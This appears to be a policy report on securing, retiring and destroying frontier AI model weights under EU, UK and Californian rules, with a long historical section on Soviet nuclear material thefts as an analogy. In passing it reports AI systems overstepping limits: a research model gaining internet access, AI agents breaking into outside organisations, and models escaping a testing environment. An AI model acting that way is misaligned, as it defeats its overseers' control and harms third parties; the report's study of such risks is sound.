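OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the pause and the changes that followed. No government ordered the pause, and OpenAI chose when to stop and resume. Its security staff stayed in place, and the pause did not extend to the public products whose revenue funds their salaries.

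A pause in training leaves different files behind than withdrawing a product does, and the most valuable are checkpoints of models that nobody outside the company has used. A checkpoint meant for resuming training also contains the training program's running records for each weight, which can make it several times larger than the weights alone. A thief doesn't need those records and can remove them before copying the weights. Engineers expect to restart in days and need the whole checkpoint within reach, so moving it to offline storage for an 11-day pause would hardly be worth the trouble.

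The changes that followed probably matter more for preventing theft than the pause itself. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, which closes one route for an intruder or the model to send weights out. A central system can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A developer with such a system could easily obey a sudden government order, but stopping the output does not protect the weight files.

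OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's withdrawal were both short, and both companies kept their security teams. The two cases are fair evidence that a healthy developer can stop a model for a few weeks without a known theft. They offer little evidence about a stop that lasts years, when engineers find other jobs and managers start to question the cost of guarding weights the company may not use.

### Orders to destroy a model

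US regulators have ordered companies to destroy AI models, though never a frontier one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has mostly done so when a company trained a model on data it had no right to use. A company allowed to keep such a model would keep most of the benefit of breaking the rules.

The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The final order, issued in May 2021, required the company to delete those photos and any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed from users' photos. In March 2022, the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The companies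 had to pay $1.5 million, delete data they had collected from young children without proper parental consent, and destroy any models or algorithms built with it.

The FTC relied mainly on sworn statements from the companies to check compliance. Each order gave the company 90 days to destroy the models and required a written statement, under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. The FTC could demand records and interview employees afterwards, and a company that breaks such an order risks large fines. Neither order required an outside expert to search the company's systems for remaining copies.

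A sworn statement may be enough for a photo app. Everalbum and Kurbo had little to gain from hiding an old model that they could no longer openly sell, and much to lose if a former employee reported them. A frontier model could be worth billions of dollars to its owner or to a foreign government, so the temptation to keep a secret copy would be far greater, and a sworn statement offers little protection if the person signing it is willing to lie.

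Honest companies can also fail to destroy everything, especially if other companies hold copies. The FTC addressed this in its December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and direct other companies to delete theirs. Because Rite Aid was in bankruptcy, the settlement needed the bankruptcy court's approval as well.

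An order can also come after the company has shut down. In December 2019, the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy data it had obtained deceptively from Facebook users, along with any work based on it. The company had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the FTC's complaint. If a company has no employees left, an order may not reach anyone who knows where the files are.

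For a frontier model, the 90 days would be the most dangerous part. Everyone at the company would know that the files were about to be deleted, and some might want to save them. An engineer who believed that the model had scientific value, or that deleting it would wrong the model itself, could take a copy without meaning to sell it. That copy would be less well protected than the original. A regulator could reduce this risk by changing the sequence so that the developer blocks all copying from its central store on the day of the order, then finds the remaining copies, and only then starts deleting. The developer could do the first step in hours and use the 90 days for the other two.

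### If every developer had to stop at once

Proposals for an international halt mostly concern the development of new models, so they would not necessarily shut down existing ones. The best-known early proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and for watermarking systems to help track leaked models. It gave no rules for who should hold the weights of unfinished models, or how.

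The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, published a much more detailed plan in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research. Members would verify the limits mainly by tracking AI chips and checking how they are used. Current applications judged safe could continue.

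A halt of this kind would be easier on security staff than a complete shutdown, because developers could still earn money from existing products. The idle weights would be those of unreleased models, unfinished training runs and any public models judged too dangerous to keep running. Many researchers would lose their current work under a ban on dangerous research. They would know a lot about the idle models, and some would still have access unless someone revoked it, so plans for a halt would need to cover both their employment and their access.

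The weights would also stay valuable for much longer. Under an effective halt, nobody would publish better models, so the best idle model would still be among the best in the world three years later. A thief would have fewer alternatives too, since training a rival model would be illegal and hard to hide.

The risk of a theft grows with the number of owners. If ten developers hold idle frontier weights, and each has a 3 percent chance of having them stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 26 percent in the first year and 60 percent over three years. These figures assume that thefts are independent and that security does not deteriorate, which is optimistic for a long halt.

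Keeping track of chips would help, because a thief needs computing power as well as the files. But the limits in the Institute's plan are better suited to preventing training than the use of a stolen model. The plan would monitor groups of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. One H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the half-terabyte version of a trillion-weight model would fit on seven of them. A thief could run it slowly, for a few users, without reaching the threshold.

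Chip tracking also cannot show how many copies of a file exist. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines how earlier security agreements handled verification. Under START I, which reduced American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, inspectors could keep a permanent watch at certain sites and examine every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item the treaty limited. This worked because missiles are large, whereas model weights can fit on a drive small enough to carry in a coat pocket. International inspectors also verify the destruction of chemical weapons, but they start from the stockpiles that governments declare, and a developer could choose not to declare a copy of the weights.

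Inspectors could at least confirm that the declared copies stay where they should. When the halt begins, the developer would give inspectors a hash of each file, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the file. An inspector who later watches the developer recompute the hash on site can confirm that the same file is still there, without taking a copy or learning anything useful about its contents. The developer might well insist on this confidentiality. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the ban on biological weapons partly to protect companies' proprietary information. Treaty members could also use tamper-evident seals and a shared log of who enters the room, but none of these measures would reveal a copy made before the first inspection.

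A halt could instead require developers to move their idle weights into a few jointly guarded facilities. With two sites instead of ten, and the same 3 percent annual risk at each, the chance of any theft over three years would fall from 60 percent to about 17 percent. But a single theft could then include several companies' best models, and each government would worry that another might seize a facility. Requiring two governments to combine parts of a key before anyone could read the files would reduce that worry. It would also protect the weights if the agreement collapsed and every member wanted its own models back first.

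## What do current rules require once a model is out of use?

No treaty yet covers the weights of retired models. What a developer must do with them depends on a European code of practice, a British code and the technical standard based on it, a Californian law, and the developer's own safety policy. Only the European code clearly specifies how long the developer must keep protecting the weights.

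### Until published or deleted

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a detailed way to comply. Commitment 6 of its *Safety & Security Chapter* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers that have signed the code to protect a model until its parameters (weights) are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Retiring a model does not meet either condition, so the duty continues for as long as the developer keeps the files.

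The Code of Practice requires a model to be deleted before the developer's duty to protect it ends. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says instead that the duty ends when the model is "decommissioned", which many engineers would take to mean switched off. A developer that relied on this summary could stop protecting the weights too early.

Each signatory to the Code decides which attackers it will guard against, but it must include insiders and a capable criminal group. The Code describes this group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who have no existing access to the target and spend several months and up to €1 million. That is close to the attacker in RAND's SL3. The Code does not name state hackers, but a signatory must add any other attackers it expects.

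### The exemption for overtaken models

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Open-weight models had overtaken Claude Opus 3 before the Code was published, so the Code's security rules never applied to it. Most models that retire on schedule will be exempt before their retirement date. The requirement to protect weights until they are deleted therefore matters mainly for models that are withdrawn early or have some ability that open models lack.

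The Code does not explain how to compare two models that are good at different things. By early December 2026, for example, an open-weight model had passed Claude Fable 5 in general ability, but probably not in hacking. Anthropic could argue that the exemption already applied. A regulator could reply that the Code lists cyberattacks among the main risks it is meant to reduce, and that its terms are meant to be interpreted with that aim. The regulator's argument seems stronger, but nobody has tested it.

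The exemption applies to one version of a model at a time. The glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) normally defines "model" as all the versions that together create a risk, but makes an exception for comparisons under Commitment 6. A developer may therefore be exempt from protecting its ordinary retired model but still have to protect a version it trained to be better at hacking.

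### The registry and other measures

Appendix 4.2 of the Code lists measures for stored weights. Several of them would fix problems that retirement creates:

| Measure | Use after retirement |
|---|---|
| A secure internal registry of every device and location that stores weights | Shows which copies to move, guard or delete |
| Access controls, with alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | Can catch an engineer saving a private copy, if anyone reads the alerts |
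| Encryption in storage and in transit, with the keys on a dedicated security chip | Makes cryptographic erasure possible |
| Decryption only into temporary memory | Leaves no readable copy on a server's disks |
| Confidential computing, where appropriate | Matters only if researchers run the model again |
| Restricted access to data centres, with regular inspections | Keeps visitors and former staff away from the drives |

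The appendix covers "unreleased" weights, which the glossary does not define. The term could mean the weights of models that are not yet on the market, or any weights that the developer has not published. The broader meaning fits the Code better, because Commitment 6 applies until the weights are published or deleted, and it would be odd for the main protections to stop at launch. Under that meaning, a closed model's weights remain unreleased while customers use the model and after it is retired. A company looking to save money could still argue for the narrower meaning.

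Appendix 4.3 requires signatories to check at least every six months which people and software may access the weights. This requirement may end when a model is retired, because it applies to weights "while in use", and a model in storage arguably isn't in use.

Signatories can replace any of the listed measures with another that achieves the same objective. They have to explain the substitution in a Model Report to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

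The office will receive less information about a model once it retires. Signatories must update the Model Report every six months only for their most capable models on the market. They must also monitor a model's effects, but under the glossary this duty ends when the model is no longer available on the market. If the developer's partners still sell access to the model in Europe, the monitoring should continue until they stop. After that, the developer must keep protecting the weights but has few occasions to report how it does so. Signatories must still report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of weights, within five days.

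The registry is also internal. The AI Office can ask for it, but the Code does not require anyone outside the company to check it against the machines, so an unrecorded copy could go unnoticed.

### Legal force and enforcement

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the Code, while other companies must show compliance another way. By September 2026, 21 companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not listed as signatories. This makes little difference for models whose weights they publish, since publication would end the duty to secure those weights anyway.

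Amazon's signature of the Code covers the models that Amazon provides, so the duty for a Claude model on Amazon's machines falls on Anthropic, which should include those machines in its registry. Anthropic had already signed the Code when the US government made it withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The government's order apparently did not require Anthropic to count or encrypt its copies of the model, but the Code called for both.

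At that time the Commission could not yet punish anyone for ignoring the rules, because its enforcement powers only began on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 three days after that cut-off, so it did not qualify for the extra time.

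The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their AI agents' break-ins at outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that the office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. None of this specifically concerned retired models. Inspectors will probably look at those last because the office is small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's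 safety chapter had recommended 100 for the office's AI safety unit.

Employees may be more likely than inspectors to know about a forgotten copy. The Commission runs a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高雅, 2026). The channel will be most useful at a company that is losing staff, if those who leave know about it.

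Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the agents' break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the uncertainty as concerning models that escape from a testing environment. The answer also matters for idle weights, because the Act regulates models that companies put on the European market, and a model shelved before release has not been put on any market. The Code's preamble refers to the whole life of a model, including its development, but if the Act turns out not to reach unreleased models, the Commission may be unable to enforce security for some of the most dangerous weights a company holds.

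### The British code and the European standard

The UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The European standards body ETSI turned it into a technical specification that April and a full European standard in December. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* names the British code as one of the standard's two foundations. The standard is meant for all kinds of AI systems, from a shop's chatbot to a frontier model, so its requirements are much less strict than the EU Code's requirements for frontier developers.

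Both documents end with a principle on disposing of data and models. In ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), it has two provisions:

- A company that decommissions a model must securely delete "applicable data and configuration details".
- A company that transfers or shares ownership of a model or its training data must "securely dispose of these assets".

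The decommissioning provision covers retired models but does not mention their weights. The weights might count as data, and the principle's title refers to disposing of models. But elsewhere the standard lists training data and model weights separately among the things a developer must protect if they could be confidential. A developer could therefore delete the settings and customer records, keep the weights, and plausibly claim to comply. Anthropic's pledge to preserve its models fits this reading but would conflict with one that required deleting the weights.

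The transfer provision is one of the few rules that directly cover a sale. Taken literally, it makes little sense, because a seller that disposed of the model would have nothing to hand over, and two companies can't share a model if one of them has to destroy it. ETSI presumably means the seller should wipe its own copies after the transfer. The provision sets no deadline for deletion and requires no proof of it.

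The standard also requires a full inventory of AI assets. National standards bodies in Europe had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption does not make the standard compulsory, but a customer, insurer or lender can require compliance in a contract. Such contracts may be the most likely way for the standard to affect a retired model.

### California's SB 53

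California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. Its main duties apply to frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer.

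The law has no provision for retired models. As with the EU Code, it is unclear whether "unreleased" covers them, but the law lacks the Code's rule about publication or deletion, which helps to answer that question. The word could reasonably cover the weights of any closed model, retired or not, but a developer could claim that it covers only models awaiting launch.

SB 53 does not set a level of security either. A company that promised little in its framework could comply with minimal security. But if a company promised to guard retired weights until deletion, California's attorney general could enforce that promise and seek up to $1 million per violation. The company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

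Developers must report certain critical safety incidents to the state, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A company that discovered a retired model's weights had been copied, and knew of no one hurt, would not have to report the theft under that category. The state might learn of it only after the thief had used the model to harm someone.

### Developers' own frameworks

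Most frontier developers had safety frameworks before any law required them. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) has annotated one such framework to show which parts come from SB 53 and which from the EU Code. METR interprets the Code as requiring a company to describe how it will meet Commitments 2 to 6. A signatory's framework should therefore cover the security of its weights until they are published or deleted, even if it never uses the word "retired".

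The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework base security requirements on what a model can do, and appear to have no separate terms for retired models. The same requirements should therefore still apply after retirement, which doesn't change what the model can do. But these frameworks rely on regular testing, and a developer has little reason to test a model it no longer sells. Better software tools can make an old model more capable than it was in its last evaluation, and this may go unnoticed without new tests.

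Anthropic once had an explicit rule about deletion. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said it would delete a model's weights if it could not protect the model adequately, even with temporary measures. A year later, it promised to preserve the weights of every model it released. Anthropic has since revised the policy, but the two promises show that a commitment to preserve weights can conflict with the need to delete those that can't be secured. A company is most likely to face this conflict when it can no longer pay for security, and by then it may also have creditors who object to destroying an asset.

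### One model through retirement, sale and liquidation

Suppose a Californian developer has signed the EU Code and had revenue of $700 million last year. It releases a closed model in Europe and the United States on 1 March, finds a dangerous fault in it, and withdraws it on 1 May. The developer files for bankruptcy on 1 June and sells the model on 15 July. On 1 August, an open-weight model overtakes the withdrawn model, and in the autumn a trustee liquidates what is left of the company.

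| Stage | EU Code | British code and European standard | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement, 1 May | Protection continues; market monitoring and six-monthly reports end | The developer deletes data and settings, perhaps not weights | The developer follows its own framework, if the weights count as "unreleased" |
| Sale, 15 July | The seller must protect its remaining copies; the buyer is bound only if it has signed | The seller should dispose of its copies, with no deadline | The buyer has the main duties only if it is a large frontier developer |
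| Overtaken, 1 August | The duty ends for the ordinary version | No change | No change |
| Liquidation, autumn | Any remaining duty has no staff to perform it | The same | The main duties end on 1 January if this year's revenue is $500 million or less |

In May, the rules work fairly well. The developer still has a security team, which has a registry to work from. Only the EU Code clearly requires the developer to keep guarding the files.

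In July, the protection depends on who the buyer is and what it plans to do. If it offers the model in Europe, it must meet the AI Act's security requirement whether or not it has signed the Code. If it only stores the weights or uses them privately in the United States, it may have no obligations to European regulators. A small American buyer would probably also fall below California's revenue threshold. Even at its peak, Character.ai earned only about $64 million a year, so a buyer of its models would be far below the threshold unless it also had much larger businesses.

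The seller still has the versions that the buyer did not want. Its duty to protect the ordinary version ends on 1 August, wherever the copies are. But if the unsold versions include a test version trained to be better at hacking, and no open model matches it, the Code still requires the seller to protect that test version.

By the autumn, there may be nobody left who can do this. The Code calls for a security team that responds to alerts, regular inspections of the data centre, and managers who allocate enough staff and money. The liquidated company has none of these. The trustee has probably never heard of the Code, and a fine does little to deter a company that is closing. In a US liquidation, such penalties generally rank behind ordinary unpaid bills, so the Commission would usually get nothing until those creditors had been paid in full.

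US law requires trustees to obey state law when they manage a bankrupt company's property. To stop a trustee from abandoning a model, a government would need a public safety law, and SB 53 may therefore be the closest thing to one. It is a poor fit because it mainly enforces the company's own promises, and its main duties can end when the developer's revenue falls. If revenue falls to $400 million in the year the developer fails, those duties end on the following 1 January, even if the test version is still stored on a disk.

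The registry would be more useful to the trustee than any of these legal duties, because it would list every recorded copy. But the Code doesn't require the company to keep a duplicate of the registry elsewhere. If the registry is in a cloud account the company has stopped paying for, or behind a password only a former engineer knows, the trustee will have to search for the copies without it.

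## What was stolen when weapons programmes shrank or were abandoned?

A trustee with no list of a model's copies would be in much the same position as the governments that inherited the Soviet Union's nuclear material. The Soviet Union had produced about 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 200 tonnes of plutonium by the time it broke up in December 1991, and nobody had a complete inventory of either. The first known theft of this material began five months later.

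Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 percent of the isotope U-235, and uranium for bombs is usually enriched to about 90 percent. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, a bomb takes about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Much of the Soviet stock was stored outside weapons, in containers one or two people could carry, and was only mildly radioactive.

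### Closed cities and paper ledgers

Soviet nuclear security relied mainly on controlling people. The weapons complex was in closed cities, behind fences and guards. The KGB, the Soviet security service, screened the staff and kept watching them. Two employees and a security officer generally had to be present when anyone handled nuclear material. Punishments were severe, and closed borders would have made it hard for a thief to find a buyer. Nuclear workers also had a lot to lose. Zaitseva and Hand (2003), in *Nuclear Smuggling Chains*, describe them as an elite whose lifestyle was out of reach for most Soviet citizens.

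Material accounting, which means keeping and checking an inventory to detect losses, got much less attention. Facilities tracked their output closely to meet production quotas, but they kept their records on paper and used standard estimates for material stuck in pipes instead of measuring it. US laboratory officials told GAO that some managers may also have kept material off the books to cover future shortfalls. A theft from such a reserve would not appear in the records. In Kazakhstan, officials came across about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium left over from a cancelled naval reactor programme. The United States later removed the uranium.

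The controls on people weakened within a few years of 1991. Inflation and late payment reduced the value of salaries, the security services lost much of their control over staff, and business visitors began entering the closed cities. An official at one major weapons site told GAO that its workers had gone unpaid for months. He said nobody had stolen nuclear material there, but gold and platinum had disappeared.

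The remaining defences were poor at stopping theft by employees. At the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, GAO staff entered a site with several hundred kilograms of weapons-usable material without showing identification. An institute official who had cleared the visit accompanied them, but the only guard they saw in the building was unarmed. A reactor institute in Obninsk had between 70,000 and 80,000 small disks of uranium and plutonium and did not know the exact number. Frontline's *Loose Nukes* (1996), a US television documentary, estimated that fewer than 100 of these disks would have been enough for a crude bomb.

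Russian prosecutors found similar weaknesses. *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security* (Mytsykov, 1995) describes a test at a factory in the closed city of Arzamas-16, in which guards let through one of every two or three people carrying material out. At Mayak, a huge plant in the Urals, the normal loss in processing ranged from 0.08 to 0.85 percent, a difference of 7.7 kilograms for each tonne processed. If the material was plutonium, almost a bomb's worth could go missing from each tonne without the loss looking abnormal.

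### Eighteen cases in ten years

Potter and Sokova (2002), in *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS*, list 18 serious cases of theft, attempted theft or smuggling from the former Soviet Union between 1991 and 2001. To get onto the list, a case needed several independent sources or an official report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. It also had to involve more than a tiny amount of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, or be worrying for some other reason. Ten of the 18 date from 1992 to 1995:

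| Place and date of discovery | Material | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Podolsk, Russia, October 1992 | 1.5 kg of uranium (90% U-235) | Police caught the thief during an unrelated investigation |
| Vilnius, Lithuania, May 1993 | About 150 g of uranium (50%) | It turned up in a bank vault, inside a shipment of beryllium |
| Andreyeva Guba, Russia, July 1993 | 1.8 kg of uranium (36%) | Security forces discovered that fuel rods were missing |
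| St Petersburg, Russia, March 1994 | 3.05 kg of uranium (90%) | Agents arrested three people trying to sell it |
| Tengen, Germany, May 1994 | 6 g of plutonium | Police were in the suspect's flat for another reason |
| Landshut, Germany, June 1994 | 0.8 g of uranium (87.7%) | Undercover police posed as buyers |
| Sevmorput, Russia, June 1994 | 4.5 kg of uranium (20%) | A man whom the sellers asked for help told the authorities |
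| Munich, Germany, August 1994 | 363 g of plutonium, in mixed fuel | Undercover police posed as buyers |
| Prague, Czech Republic, December 1994 | 2.7 kg of uranium (87.7%) | An anonymous caller told police which car it was in |
| Moscow, Russia, June 1995 | 1.7 kg of uranium (21%) | Security agents ran a sting operation |

The uranium in these ten cases totals about 15.4 kilograms, less than one bomb would need, and some of it was barely enriched enough to count. This was about one part in 78,000 of what the Soviet Union had produced. Enough for a bomb would have been only one part in 48,000, so even a small error in the accounts could hide the loss of that much.

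Andreyeva Guba was the only one of the ten cases in which someone discovered the theft because material was missing. The thieves there had forced a padlock, so the loss could be noticed without careful accounting. GAO likewise concluded that the authorities had so far detected smuggling by chance rather than through the systems meant to detect it.

Potter and Sokova conclude that in most of the ten cases an employee stole the material alone, because of dire economic circumstances, and then made an amateurish attempt to sell it. "Alone" is probably too strong. They could not confirm where the material came from in five of the cases, so it is hard to know who took it. One man clearly carried out the Podolsk theft, but the thefts at the two naval sites each involved at least two people. In the Moscow case, police arrested an employee of a fuel plant along with two other sellers. No large organisation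 seems to have planned any of these thefts.

One leak could account for three of the ten cases, so there may have been fewer than ten separate thefts. Frontline traced the Landshut, Munich and Prague material to the same trader in Obninsk. The uranium from Landshut and Prague also had the same enrichment, 87.7 percent.

### Podolsk, 1992

Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer, had worked for more than 25 years at Luch, a nuclear research plant in Podolsk, south of Moscow. His job included weighing and recording highly enriched uranium. In 1992, prices began to rise much faster than his salary. Then he read a newspaper article about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium, and decided to do the same.

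He explained his method in a 1996 Frontline interview, *Yuri Smirnov*, which has the wrong first name in its title. When his colleagues went out to smoke, he poured uranium powder into a small glass vial, wiped it clean and hid it in his bag. The exits had no radiation detectors, and nobody searched bags. At home he emptied the vial into a jar on his balcony, and the next day he took the packaging back to the plant to be burned with the other waste.

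The plant's accounts did not show the theft because they allowed for a processing loss of about 3 percent. Smirnov knew that if he worked neatly he could save about 1 percent a month for himself. If he handled 40 kilograms a month, the plant would have accepted a loss of 1.2 kilograms, and he could have taken 400 grams of that. In four months he would have had 1.6 kilograms, close to the 1,538 grams investigators later weighed.

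Accounts of the theft differ in the details. Potter and Sokova say it lasted five months, while Smirnov remembered three and a half. Zaitseva and Hand put each theft at 25 to 30 grams, but Smirnov said a vial held about 60 grams. At that size he would have needed about 26 vials, which fits the 25 to 30 thefts Camp reports in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*.

Smirnov stopped stealing uranium when he had more than the people in the article. On 9 October 1992, he packed it in lead and went to the railway station, intending to walk around Moscow and drop hints at the offices of trading firms. On the platform he met some neighbours, who had been drinking. Police suspected the neighbours of stealing batteries from the factory where they worked, and arrested all four men, including Smirnov. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* says instead that police suspected Smirnov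 himself of stealing equipment. In both versions, the police were not looking for uranium, and nobody at Luch had noticed that any was missing.

He had hoped to make about $500, two years' salary, and buy a refrigerator and a gas stove. A court gave him three years' probation. Camp, who works at the US nuclear laboratory Sandia, points out that a rule against working alone with the uranium would probably have helped to catch or stop him. The Soviet system generally had such a rule, but evidently nobody enforced it in his laboratory.

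### Sevmorput, 1993

The largest completed theft on Potter and Sokova's list took place in November 1993 at Sevmorput, a naval shipyard in Murmansk. A naval officer walked out at night with 4.5 kilograms of uranium meant for submarine reactors. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Loose Nukes'* reports that his brother, who worked at the shipyard, had told him that it was poorly guarded.

The officer hid the uranium in a garage, where it stayed for about seven months because the thieves had no buyer. In June 1994, one suspect's brother asked a co-worker to help find a customer, and the co-worker told the authorities. The two main thieves each received three and a half years in prison, according to Ewell's *NIS Nuclear Smuggling since 1995* (1998).

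The 4.5 kilograms stolen weighed three times as much as the uranium Smirnov took from Podolsk, but it was less useful for a bomb. At 20 percent enrichment, it contained about 0.9 kilograms of U-235, compared with about 1.35 kilograms in Smirnov's uranium.

The navy had already had a warning four months earlier, when thieves stole fuel from a nearby base at Andreyeva Guba. Frontline's *Andreeva Guba* describes how they cut an alarm wire exposed on the ground, prised off a padlock with a metal bar, and carried away two eight-foot fuel rods. One of the thieves was the guard at the alarm post. Investigators suspected him immediately and soon recovered the uranium. But protecting one store after a theft does not secure the others, and the country could not fix all 80 to 100 such sites in four months.

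### Sukhumi, 1992–1997

The I. N. Vekua Physics and Technology Institute in Sukhumi, on the Black Sea coast of Georgia, dates from 1945 and worked on the Soviet bomb. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the surrounding region of Abkhazia fought a war to break away from Georgia. According to StrategyPage's *NBC Weapons* (2002), the last 200 scientists and technicians fled in 1993.

A 1992 inventory recorded about 2 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. The conflict kept outsiders from checking it for five years. Russian inspectors who got in at the end of 1997 found the institute abandoned and the uranium gone. An IAEA mission in 2001 did not find it either. If the uranium was stolen, this is the only completed theft on Potter and Sokova's list from which nobody has recovered any material.

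The amount missing is uncertain. In 2001, Valter Kashiya, a senior official of the institute, said that only 655 grams were missing and that the uranium had been found in Poland. A year later he said that 655 grams was the stock of his own laboratory, and that the whole institute might have had 2 kilograms or more. By then he feared that someone had sold it to terrorists or to Iraq. Neither Georgia nor Poland has confirmed any recovery, and Potter and Sokova note that Georgia never reported the loss to the IAEA.

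Bellona (2005), an environmental group, reports that the institute's director told a Russian news agency in 2005 that all radioactive substances were in proper storage, and that the IAEA had been able to see this in 2002. The Moscow Times' *In Stalin's Bomb Laboratory, Dreams of Preservation* also mentions a United Nations inspection that found all the nuclear material in order. These statements don't necessarily contradict the loss, because an inspector can confirm that everything in a storeroom is safe without knowing what used to be there. The 1992 inventory is better evidence, though it came from a country whose inventories were often wrong.

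If somebody did steal the uranium, nobody knows who did it or in which of the five years. An employee could have taken it before leaving, a soldier could have found it during the war, or someone could have entered the empty building later. Counting Sukhumi as an insider theft is therefore misleading, and Zaitseva and Hand do not classify it that way.

### What the known cases leave out

Almost everyone on Potter and Sokova's list was caught. A careful thief who already had a buyer would probably not appear on it, so the list may cover only unskilled thieves. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Smuggling and International Terrorism* warns that many incidents might go undetected or unreported.

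There is some evidence of a larger theft. Police seized a few grams of highly enriched uranium in Bulgaria in 1999, in Paris in 2001 and in Moldova in 2011, each time in the same kind of container. Scientists traced all three samples to a single stockpile and dated the production of one to about October 1993. The sellers all claimed to have more. US officials told the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, that intelligence agencies now believe thieves took enough for a bomb from Russia and have been looking for a buyer ever since.

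The officials were anonymous and their assessment is classified. The physical evidence also fits a much smaller theft. Russian plants keep small glass tubes of material from each production run as reference samples, and the seized tubes looked like these. Nuclear security expert Matthew Bunn suggested that a thief could have put a roomful of samples in a suitcase. Three of those samples would match perfectly, and a seller with a few grams has good reason to promise kilograms.

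Many of the buyers were police. Potter and Sokova say this was true in most cases, although they mention a sting in only three of the ten early cases in their table. A sting shows that somebody can obtain the material, but not that anyone else wants it. At Landshut, a man offered an undercover buyer military aircraft and handguns, and the buyer then asked him for plutonium or uranium. Russian officials accused Western agents of creating an artificial market. After the Munich case, which brought plutonium into Germany on a passenger flight, German politicians investigated their own intelligence service. Ewell suggests that agents may have become less willing to pursue such cases, which would reduce the number of known thefts even if the real number stayed the same.

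Official figures are unreliable and may be too low or too high. At various times, Russian officials denied that anyone had stolen weapons-usable material, spoke of 23 attempted thefts in ten years, and referred to 52 thefts of nuclear material. In 2002, the head of Russia's nuclear regulator admitted to losses of "grams of weapons-grade" uranium (Bellona 2002), far less than the kilograms in the known cases. Some Russian analysts suspect that their government altered or invented the St Petersburg case to have something to report to the IAEA. Newspapers often called any seized uranium weapons-grade and seldom printed a correction.

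Totals therefore vary by source. *Fissile Material Trafficking in the Newly Independent States (NIS) 1991-2001* (2001), from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lists 13 confirmed thefts and one attempt. Potter and Sokova's list, from the same centre seven months later, has 18 cases. By the IAEA's figures, police recovered 8.73 kilograms of stolen uranium and plutonium between 1993 and 2001. The total in a Stanford University database is more than 40 kilograms, partly because its criteria are looser.

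The largest item on the list is an attempted theft of 18.5 kilograms of nuclear material near Chelyabinsk in 1998, which may not have happened. The regional security service announced that it had stopped a group of employees before they removed anything, and a ministry official later confirmed that the material was highly enriched uranium. But the announcement came two days before the annual holiday for Russia's secret services, no trial was reported, and some Russian researchers think the regional office made the story up to impress Moscow.

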